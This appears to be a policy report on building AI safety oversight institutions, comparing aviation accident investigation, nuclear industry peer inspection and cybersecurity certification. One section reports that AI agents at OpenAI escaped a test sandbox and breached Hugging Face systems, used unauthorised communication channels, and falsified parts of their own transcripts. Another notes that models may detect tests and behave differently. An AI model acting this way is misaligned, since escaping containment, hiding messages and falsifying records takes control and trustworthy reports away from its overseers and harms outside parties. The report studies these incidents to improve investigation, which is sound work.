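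The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over receiving the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, may phone the reporter for details. They then remove identifying details, return the name slip to the reporter, put the report in a public database, and warn the FAA or the manufacturer if the hazard looks urgent.

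The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. If it learns of a violation another way, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided that the violator filed a report within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA has now received about two million reports. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed.

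AI safety couldn't simply copy this bargain. The FAA can offer to waive the suspension of a pilot's licence, but AI researchers have no licence to suspend. They are more likely to fear dismissal, a lawsuit over confidential information or the loss of their shares, so they would need protection from their employers. A regulator with the power to fine AI companies could, however, offer them reduced penalties for prompt reports.

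### Safety management systems

An airline may go years without an accident to learn from, so Annex 19 calls for it to look for hazards continuously through a safety management system. The airline adopts a safety policy and names a senior executive who is accountable for it. It identifies hazards and reduces the risks, checks whether its measures are working, and trains its staff to take part.

Suppose an airline's flight data show crews often descending too fast towards one runway. The safety manager estimates how likely this is to cause a crash and how bad the crash would be. She might find that controllers are clearing aircraft to descend too late, agree a new procedure with them, and check the data again three months later. If the fast descents continue, the airline has to try something else. The executive controls the budget, so he can't easily claim that safety was another department's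 job.

Leading AI companies have internal safety frameworks that broadly resemble an airline's safety system. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities, set thresholds and adopt safeguards when a model crosses them. But a regulator inspects an airline's system and can ground the airline.

Collecting data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The NTSB found that in roughly the three years before the 2025 collision, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. A regulator's own safety system may also need checking. Six senators introduced a bill in 2026 to review how the FAA runs its safety management system, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Duckworth, Warner, Markey, Shaheen & Klobuchar Reintroduce Legislation*.

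### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. When the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. It had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

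The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but FAA engineers didn't fully understand the change, and the FAA left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Pilots' manuals didn't describe the software. Two aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after bad sensor readings caused the software to push their noses down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

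Boeing's engineers were qualified, but they had to act for the regulator while depending on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Congressional investigators published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure in this role. Some deadline pressure is normal in any engineering job, and the survey didn't show that undue pressure caused the crashes. Still, a company that chooses who checks its work can easily avoid picking people who are likely to object.

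The FAA was also too slow to act on what it knew. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and outlawed interference with their work.

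A government that wanted to certify frontier models would probably depend on company staff even more than the FAA did, because outsiders know so little about the models. Licensing those staff would do little to protect their independence. Giving someone outside the company the power to appoint them, hear their objections and prevent their dismissal would protect it better.

### How far does the comparison hold?

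Airlines fly the same design for decades. A fault that investigators find in one aircraft probably exists in hundreds more, and the fix stays useful as long as the design is in service. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so a report that takes a year may describe a model that nobody uses anymore. Some findings would still apply to later models, for example that a company's training rewards cheating or that its staff can't tell test traffic from an attack.

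The number of flights matters as well. If each flight has the same independent chance *p* of a fatal crash, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives about 3/*n* as the highest value of *p* reasonably compatible with a clean record. After 30 million flights without a fatal crash, the risk is probably below 1 in 10 million per flight. After 30 model releases without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 10 per release. It could be even higher for the thirtieth model, which may have abilities that the first 29 lacked.

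Counting individual uses of a model instead would give billions of cases, but these are far from independent because copies of a model share its flaws.

Plane crashes are also hard to miss, while an AI system may do something harmful that looks like ordinary work. An aeroplane can't alter its flight recorder, but an AI system may produce a false record of what it did. However, if the company has kept the model and the test environment, AI investigators can do something air investigators can't, which is to run the same situation a thousand times and see how often the model misbehaves. They can also study many near misses, since a company can log everything an agent does.

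These differences are a stronger argument against copying aviation's statistical methods than against copying its institutions. AI safety still needs an independent body to get the records, decide what happened and publish its findings.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

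OpenAI investigated the breach itself and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the models did and the terms on which OpenAI let the three investigate. Two of them worked for METR and the third was Redwood's chief scientist.

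They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They substantially revised their report both times. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and agreed on seven questions with them. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general account of the terms.

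METR had already set out what a thorough investigation would need, so we can compare that with what the three investigators got.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete records of what the models did | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
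| To interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | No access, since training was outside the agreed scope |
| To retrain models without parts of the data, as an extra test | No such experiments |

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly either, and had to ask for each dataset. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by looking for signs of intrusion. On the third, they got a much larger set that covered almost every agent known to have used the models' main unauthorised communication channel.

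Even then, three people couldn't read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the breach. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record, apparently as small experiments.

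The investigation was worth doing, and OpenAI let the investigators publish unflattering findings. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclosed. OpenAI did remove some information about how the main research model was trained, which is a serious gap because the reasons for a model's behaviour may well lie in its training. The investigation's scope also excluded some questions from the start, including whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. Agents had been using unauthorised channels during training since May, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate why nobody had stopped them. An air accident report that left out the maintenance records and the airline's response to earlier warnings would seem badly incomplete.

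The terms also vary from one company to another. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's own account of its risks. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems. In each case, though, a company under scrutiny had the final say over what outsiders could see or publish.

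### What a standing body would add

A permanent investigation board could open an inquiry without an invitation, set its own questions, and examine the months before an incident as well as the company's response. It could also require companies to preserve evidence, as airlines must preserve wreckage. OpenAI told the investigators that the main research model wasn't available even to its own researchers. Under a preservation rule, the company might have kept a copy that outsiders could test.

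Such a board could also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) documented 44 incidents at leading developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A board that saw all such cases might notice that several companies had the same weak safeguard, and could later check whether they had fixed it. METR can do some of this, but only with the companies' cooperation.

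American legislators have proposed two similar boards, neither with the power to regulate. Senator Edward Markey's would have five members and could subpoena evidence. It would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, as in aviation.

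The other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a board inside CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would find causes without assigning civil or criminal liability. It would need a majority vote to open each investigation. Its position inside an agency is a weakness. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board belonged to the same department as CISA until January 2025, when the incoming administration dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation. The NTSB left its parent department partly to avoid that kind of dependence.

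Both boards would concentrate on cyber incidents. They could probably have investigated the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not a model that deceived its overseers in a laboratory without breaking into anything. A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, but only those that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

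A board would also need investigators. The NTSB has about 400 staff for all forms of transport and can hire from industries with many experienced pilots and engineers. A new AI board with only 30 investigators would be almost as big as METR, and would have to recruit from METR and the AI companies. Someone who had just left OpenAI would understand its systems well but couldn't credibly investigate decisions she had helped to make. Unless the board trained its own people, it would spend its first few years sorting out these conflicts of interest while weakening METR, which does the work now.

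## How fast did cybersecurity and nuclear power build their safety workforces?

Cybersecurity specialists founded their main certifying body in 1989 but did not get their first chartered title, in Britain, until 2023. Most people in the field still don't need a credential to work. American nuclear power moved much faster. Within about ten years of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry and its regulator changed how plant staff trained, how examiners tested them and who inspected their work.

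AI safety has fourteen years until 2040. Like cybersecurity, it is a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly and anyone can claim to be an expert. As in nuclear power, a few companies run a technology whose worst accidents could harm people far away.

### Thirty years of security certificates

Computer auditors were the first to get a certificate, in 1978. Security specialists still had no widely accepted equivalent in 1989, when several groups of them formed a consortium now called ISC2. They agreed on a common body of knowledge in 1992, and in 1994 ISC2 launched a certificate based on it, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). Nearly 50 people earned it in its first year, according to ISC2 (2024). Bradbury (2024), in *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros*, reports that Ira Winkler, now a critic of ISC2, got his certificate before there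 was an exam.

Today's CISSP candidates need an exam pass, an endorsement from an existing member, and five years of relevant paid work, though a degree can replace one of the years. They must also accept a code of ethics, which ISC2's board enforces. ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional* describes the CISSP as a mid-level certificate.

Outside recognition of the CISSP came slowly. It has held accreditation from an American standards body since about 2004, according to ISC2 (2024). In 2005, the US Defense Department began requiring people in its security posts, including contractors, to hold a certificate from an approved list that included the CISSP. The software engineering exam never had such a requirement from a large employer. By the end of 2025, about 191,000 people held the CISSP, according to ISC2's *2025 Annual Report*.

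Even so, that is only about 3.5% of the 5.5 million people ISC2 counts as working in cybersecurity. If ISC2 expels someone for misconduct, they lose the certificate but can usually keep working.

If an AI safety body opened in 2026 and followed ISC2's timetable, it would have a certificate in 2031, accreditation in 2041, and its first big employer to require the certificate in 2042. It could probably write an exam sooner by copying ISC2's methods, but that wouldn't do much to shorten the wait for an employer like the Defense Department to require the certificate.

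### Agreeing on what the jobs are

For years, American employers used cybersecurity job titles inconsistently. The US government set up the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE) in 2010, partly to fix this. NICE published the first full version of its framework of roles and skills about three years later, and the 2017 edition described 52 work roles. The framework lists each role's tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. For example, a vulnerability assessment analyst checks networks for weaknesses and has to know how attackers exploit them.

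Colleges can use the framework to design courses, and employers can use it to write job adverts, but federal agencies had trouble applying it accurately. In 2015, Congress told them to label their security and computing posts with the framework's codes. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office found that 22 of 24 large agencies had labelled some of their computing jobs as non-computing.

AI has now unsettled cybersecurity's list of roles again. In October 2026, ISC2 announced a coalition to help employers describe jobs that combine AI and security. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, said that banks and hospitals still described such jobs very differently, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026). It's a little discouraging that a field with a sixteen-year-old framework programme still needs help describing its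 jobs. But a list of roles is much easier to produce than an exam, and AI safety could write one without deciding who is competent to do the jobs.

Britain went further and created professional titles. The UK Cyber Security Council opened as an independent body in 2021, obtained a royal charter, and registered its first chartered professionals in 2023. Established associations, including ISC2, assess candidates on its behalf. Candidates apply in a specialism, such as security testing or audit and assurance, and the council awards titles at several levels, so junior staff can earn one before they qualify for chartered status.

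The council built this in about two years because the assessors already existed. The government consulted in 2022 on whether the law should stop unqualified people from using certain job titles, but British security specialists can still practise without the council's titles.

### Workforce figures and the "gap"

Estimates of the cybersecurity workforce differ even more than those for AI safety. The consultancy BCG put it at 7.1 million people worldwide in 2024, well above ISC2's estimate for the same year.

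| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2024 | Cybersecurity workers worldwide | 7.1 million |
| ISC2, 2024 | Cybersecurity workers worldwide, leaving out China and India | 5.5 million |
| ISC2, 2024 | Cybersecurity workers in the United States | 1.3 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | American jobs as information security analysts | 192,900 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of nearly seven. The bureau counts a single occupation, while ISC2 also counts other workers responsible for security, such as IT managers. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), a US government study, attributes such differences to the mix of methods and definitions in earlier efforts, and proposes a lower and an upper bound instead of one number. A similar range would suit estimates of the AI safety workforce.

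The narrow official count is better for measuring growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* projects a 21% increase, to 233,400 jobs by 2035. The bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year, but only about 4,100 would be additional jobs, and the rest would replace people who leave.

The bureau's record suggests treating this with caution. It expected the number of analysts to grow from 75,100 in 2012 to 102,500 by 2022, but the actual number in 2022 was 168,900, according to O*NET OnLine. From 2012 to 2025 the occupation grew by about 7.5% a year without a licensing requirement. That is fast for an established occupation, but only about a third of McAleese's fitted rate for technical AI safety.

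A much larger number dominated public discussion. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the worldwide "workforce gap" at 4.8 million people. Journalists and training companies often treated such figures as millions of unfilled jobs, but the formula in ISC2 (2024) measures something else:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it).

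Suppose a country has 1,000 security workers and its employers say they need 1,500. Over the next year 200 people will enter the field and 100 will leave, a net gain of 100. ISC2's workforce gap is then 500 − 100, or 400. Employers may have advertised only 50 jobs, because the security managers who want more staff don't control the budget. ISC2 says the gap isn't an estimate of current openings. But its *(ISC)2 Report Finds Cybersecurity Workforce Gap Has Increased* (2018) says that year's calculation of demand included openings, which may have encouraged people to confuse the two.

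Another problem with the 2024 figure is that ISC2 left China and India out of its workforce estimate, for lack of reliable data, but included them in its gap estimate, where they account for 3.1 million. ISC2 then added the two estimates to get a total need of 10.2 million, even though they don't cover the same countries. In the countries that both estimates cover, the gap is about 1.6 million, or 30% of the workforce, compared with 87% when calculated from the published totals.

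In the same year, the workforce grew by only 0.1% while the gap grew by 19%. Respondents named lack of budget as the main cause of shortages, ahead of lack of talent. A security chief told Bradbury that his company knew it needed more staff but had no money to hire them. Another analyst objected that the gap implied more people should buy ISC2's certificates. ISC2 does have an interest in reporting a large gap, although its surveys also reported the layoffs and hiring freezes that critics cited against it.

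ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the workforce gap in 2025. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) explains that respondents now considered a shortage of skills more important than a shortage of staff. The 2024 survey had found that 31% of security teams had no entry-level staff. A field can apparently report a shortage of millions of workers and still offer beginners few places to learn. Similarly, AI safety turns away most applicants while METR can't fill its posts.

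Demand for cybersecurity workers can reverse quickly. American employers posted about 245,000 cybersecurity jobs in the first nine months of 2024, then 320,000 and 236,000 in the same months of 2025 and 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026). That rise of 31% and fall of 26% is a reason not to project LinkedIn's figure of 91% growth in AI safety vacancies more than a year or so ahead.

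The mix of jobs also changed. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that governance, risk and compliance jobs rose from 9.4% of postings in 2023 to 14.8%, largely because employers wanted more lawyers. It also reports that adverts for penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, nearly halved in a year. Regulation may likewise create more AI safety work for lawyers than for people who test models.

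### The advice to wait

In 2013, a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, considered whether cybersecurity should become a profession. Its report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?*, advised against treating the whole field as one occupation and recommended professionalising a particular occupation only if it met two conditions.

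The first was that the occupation had well-defined characteristics, including stable knowledge and duties, boundaries with neighbouring jobs, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards. The second was credible evidence of problems in the existing workforce, such as poor skills or a lack of accountability.

Even then, the benefits had to outweigh the drawbacks. The committee worried that new requirements would keep workers out when employers already needed more of them, and that a certificate might make an employer too confident about a candidate. It also saw two risks in setting a standard too early. The knowledge could be out of date by the time everyone agreed on it (obsolescence), or workers could learn what the standard requires and then stop developing (ossification). The committee preferred encouraging credentials to requiring them, at least at first.

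The advice has held up fairly well. In 2025, security teams most often lacked skills in AI, followed by cloud security, and an exam whose content was set in 2013 would have covered very little AI. Britain awards titles by specialism, which fits the committee's view that different parts of the field would mature at different times. The number of American analysts more than doubled under voluntary certification.

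Obsolescence was less of an obstacle than the committee feared, because ISC2 revises its exams every few years and requires members to keep studying. The supply argument has also weakened, since by 2024 many employers were short of budget more than candidates. Nobody tried a compulsory standard across the field, so we don't know whether one would have prevented breaches over the decade. The closest example is the Defense Department's rule, which set a requirement for selected posts, much as the committee would have wanted.

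Most AI safety work would fail the committee's first condition today. Evaluators can't rely on stable knowledge when a new model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Protecting model weights comes closer to meeting the condition, and it is also better suited to licensing than most of the field's work. A requirement could start there before alignment research settles.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

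On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

The operators already had licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. That October, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's exams. But their training hadn't prepared them for this accident, and the simulator they practised on couldn't reproduce it. Operators at another plant had made much the same mistake in 1977 but caught it in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn the other plants, but it didn't.

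Nuclear power already had full-time jobs, a regulator and a compulsory licence, but it lacked training that matched real emergencies and a reliable way for plants to learn from each other's mistakes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1979 | Utilities open the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) |
| 1980 | INPO begins inspecting plants and circulating lessons from incidents |
| Early 1980s | INPO begins accrediting training programmes |
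| 1985 | The industry sets up a national academy to oversee training standards |
| 1987 | The NRC writes simulator tests into its licensing rules |
| 1991 | Plants reach the deadline for having a suitable simulator |
| 1993 | The NRC issues a rule on training, after a court tells it to |

INPO is a private body that the utilities fund. Its inspection teams combine permanent staff with experienced people on loan from other plants. They typically spend about two weeks at a plant, watching crews work and comparing what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade and reports to the company's chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how one another's plants did, so a bad grade embarrasses someone who can pay to fix the plant's problems.

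Borrowing staff from other plants also eases the shortage of inspectors. A visiting shift manager helps inspect for two weeks and returns to their own plant having seen how another one works. AI safety has a similar shortage of senior people, and lending them between organisations for short periods might make better use of their time than hiring them into a permanent inspectorate.

A trainee operator now spends well over a year preparing for the NRC's exam. In the exam, she takes a written test, explains procedures while walking through the plant, and works with a crew in a simulator of her plant's control room. Examiners introduce faults, such as a stuck valve combined with a misleading instrument, and watch how she responds. Her licence covers only the plant or units on which she qualified. It lasts six years, and throughout that time she trains in the classroom and simulator every few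 weeks and takes an operating test every year.

Reactor simulator tests are a good example to follow for testing judgement in AI safety. Examiners could give an AI evaluator the records of a past incident, hide some of the evidence, and see whether she can still work out what went wrong. But they couldn't simulate what a future AI model will do. Reactor simulators work because engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate what happens when a pump fails, and researchers don't understand AI models that well.

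### Did the plants get safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Since then the figure has mostly been around 90% or higher. Output is an indirect measure of safety, since a plant that keeps breaking down produces less and is more often in an abnormal state. Unplanned automatic shutdowns are a closer measure. The average reactor had roughly seven a year in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s.

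INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement, because the NRC imposed many new requirements at the same time and equipment improved. Later, some utilities sold their reactors to companies that ran several. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with an increase of about 10% in operating performance. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence than operating performance that the post-accident reforms worked, because most of that fall came before the sales.

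The United States hasn't had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that a few decades without one, across about 100 reactors, are limited evidence of safety. There have also been narrow escapes. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspections by the regulator and INPO had missed it.

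### Would frontier developers do the same?

About 55 American utilities owned or were building nuclear plants in 1979, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. There are even fewer frontier AI developers. But the utilities had local monopolies, so they could advise a company in another state on running its reactor without helping a competitor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things that Anthropic wants to keep secret. Neutral inspectors would avoid this problem, but they would have to come from the few qualified people who don't work for a developer.

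The utilities also expected that a second accident anywhere might close every plant. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called them "hostages of each other" for this reason. Since 1975, the law has also required every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation if damages from an accident at any plant exceed the available insurance. The limit on this contribution was originally $5 million per reactor and is now more than $150 million.

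AI companies don't share losses in this way. A serious accident at one company might lead to strict laws that hurt all of them, but that company's customers might equally move to its rivals. A developer that expected to gain those customers would have less reason to help a competitor fix its safeguards. Governments could change that incentive by making developers pay into a shared compensation fund, although a fund large enough for a catastrophe would be hard to design.

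INPO also needed the backing of the regulator, the NRC. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little improvement. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was shut and earning nothing. No American agency can close a frontier model's data centre for comparable reasons, so an AI version of INPO would have little backing if a member ignored it.

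Insurance added a smaller, steadier pressure. The utilities' own mutual insurer required INPO membership for coverage and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so chief executives could see part of the cost of a bad inspection in their premiums. AI developers have no general duty to insure against the harm their models cause, and insurers have little past data for pricing that risk. As with the utilities, a mutual insurer owned by the developers might be willing to start offering coverage before good data existed.

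Funding is one area where AI companies compare well with nuclear utilities. State regulators generally let utilities charge customers for training and simulators. Frontier AI developers can't count on recovering such costs from their customers, but they have raised so much capital that a few hundred inspectors and trainers would be a small expense.

Nuclear power had a better supply of trained people than AI safety has. The US Navy had been running reactors since the 1950s, and INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. INPO could hire people who already shared strict habits for operating reactors, and the industry mostly had to retrain existing staff. AI safety would have to create much of its workforce while deciding what to teach.

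After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, a presidential commission recommended an oil industry safety institute modelled on INPO. The commission noted that oil companies, unlike nuclear utilities, compete with each other and guard their technology. It wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but the companies opened their Center for Offshore Safety within that group in 2011.

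## Which professional bodies, codes and credentials does AI safety have?

Anyone can work in AI safety without joining an association, following a code or holding a certificate. Several organisations sell certificates, and a few have written codes for auditors, but no regulator or leading AI company seems to require any of them. The certificates mostly cover how ordinary companies govern the AI they build or buy, which is only loosely related to testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

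Britain has the most developed national plan to change this. Its government wants AI assurance, which includes auditing, to become a recognised profession, and has asked BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to lead the work.

### Britain's plan for assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a market in which customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. It found some certificates, but none from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance firms said they had trouble hiring people with the right mix of skills in machine learning, law and governance. They trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

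The roadmap estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain, about eleven times McAleese's count of the AI safety field worldwide. The two figures must therefore cover very different kinds of work. AI assurance includes checking recruitment software for bias and hospital software for accuracy. People who test frontier models would be a small minority in a profession designed for all 12,500.

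The government considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It thought certifying methods was premature, because the technical standards are new and a certificate might suggest agreement that doesn't exist. Certifying a security product under an older international scheme, the Common Criteria, took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. Accrediting firms would have been difficult because their services vary so much that few general requirements would suit them all. So the government chose to start by certifying people.

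This choice is a little odd, since examiners also need to know which methods are sound before they can test anyone on them. But a code of ethics can come before technical standards. The government also accepted that it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, and gave a consortium three preparatory tasks for the first year.

The first is a voluntary code of ethics, which BCS says should cover independence and accountability as well as behaviour. BCS also says a professional register is a likely way to show who follows the code. A register would help enforce the code if its keeper could strike people off, but anyone struck off could still sell audits.

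The second task is to create a skills framework, much like the American one for cybersecurity jobs. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, did some of the groundwork by studying what auditors need to know. It found that people who audit a company's governance rely more on leadership and strategy, while those who assess the technology need deep knowledge of complex AI systems. Both need to understand regulation, the sector they work in and a system's wider effects on society. Nobody has turned this into a standard course. *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes a speaker who called the training "all self-driven, self-paced learning".

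The consortium's third task is to map the information each kind of assurance requires. A governance audit may need only documents, while a technical audit may need the training data or full access to the model's inner workings. Companies worry about giving away secrets, and some hand over more than the auditor needs, which creates security risks. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, where evaluators can test a model without taking a copy away. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

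For frontier models, the information map may be the most useful of the three. The outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face breach couldn't run the main model or search its training data. A published list of what such an investigation requires would have made it harder for OpenAI to defend refusing that access, though it wouldn't have forced the company to grant it.

Once these tasks are complete, the consortium can begin work on certification. It will probably start with auditors because, according to the roadmap, they are especially important to independent checking and auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. Both reasons are sensible, but the mature part of auditing mostly concerns older systems that make predictions, such as software that ranks job applicants. Even a rigorous certificate based on that work could be weak evidence that its holder can evaluate a frontier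 model.

### What the consortium had done by late 2026

The government announced the consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS chairs it, and the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. No frontier developer is a founding member, though companies can give their views through an advisory group. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, leads that group, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

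Six weeks later, a new prime minister abolished the department that had convened the consortium. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but didn't mention AI assurance. Penketh wrote in a BCS article, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, that BCS was still waiting to hear which department would take over the consortium. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, worried that the reorganisation could disrupt work on AI regulation and governance, Computer Weekly reported.

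By September 2026, the consortium had started on all three tasks, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), but Britain still had no agreed skills framework for AI assurance and no professional body to uphold standards. That December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* said the roadmap was still being delivered, and the consortium doesn't seem to have published a finished code, framework or map by then. The consortium isn't late, since its first year runs until the middle of 2027. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods has moved more slowly. It was due to open to applicants in spring 2026, but techUK was still planning a discussion that September about what it should pay for.

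The UK Cyber Security Council registered its first chartered professionals about two years after it opened. If AI assurance took as long after finishing its preparations in mid-2027, the first auditors would join a register in 2029. Employers would then have eleven years to start relying on the register before 2040. But AI assurance has fewer people qualified to be assessors than cybersecurity had, so 2029 is probably optimistic.

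BCS has its own interest in the plan succeeding, because it awards chartered status and has recommended that AI practitioners be required to register professionally, ideally as chartered members. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026 that four out of five members surveyed wanted recognised ethical training or certification. People who have joined a professional body are more likely to value professional credentials, so the survey is weak evidence of demand among AI workers generally. It is better evidence that BCS could find candidates for a first exam, whereas the American software engineering exam failed to attract candidates.

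### Where practitioners agree

Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, interviewed 15 people who worked in assurance, model evaluation, standards or training (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, *Going pro?*, 2025). The interviewees agreed that an assurance team needs technical knowledge to test a system, legal knowledge to turn laws into testable requirements, and experience of managing risk.

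They also agreed that hardly anyone has all three in depth. Most preferred a team of specialists to a single generalist, provided the specialists could understand one another. This complicates any plan to certify individuals, because a lawyer and a statistician might do an excellent audit together even if neither could pass an exam in the other's subject. Groves and colleagues recommend a certificate with separate tracks, so that each could qualify in their own field.

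The interviewees agreed on little else. Those from financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for a formal check against a defined standard, with consequences for failing, while others used the word loosely because clients understood it. Interviewees also disagreed about which methods matter, partly because they worked on different systems. One said evaluating AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, was "80% non-overlapping" with evaluating existing generative models.

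Interviewees also disagreed over who should award certificates. Many suggested their own organisation, and several did the same when asked who should write the standards. These answers may be sincere, but they make it hard for any one organisation to win general acceptance. Interviewees broadly agreed that a government or a national accreditation scheme should back whichever organisation awards the certificates, which supports the British approach.

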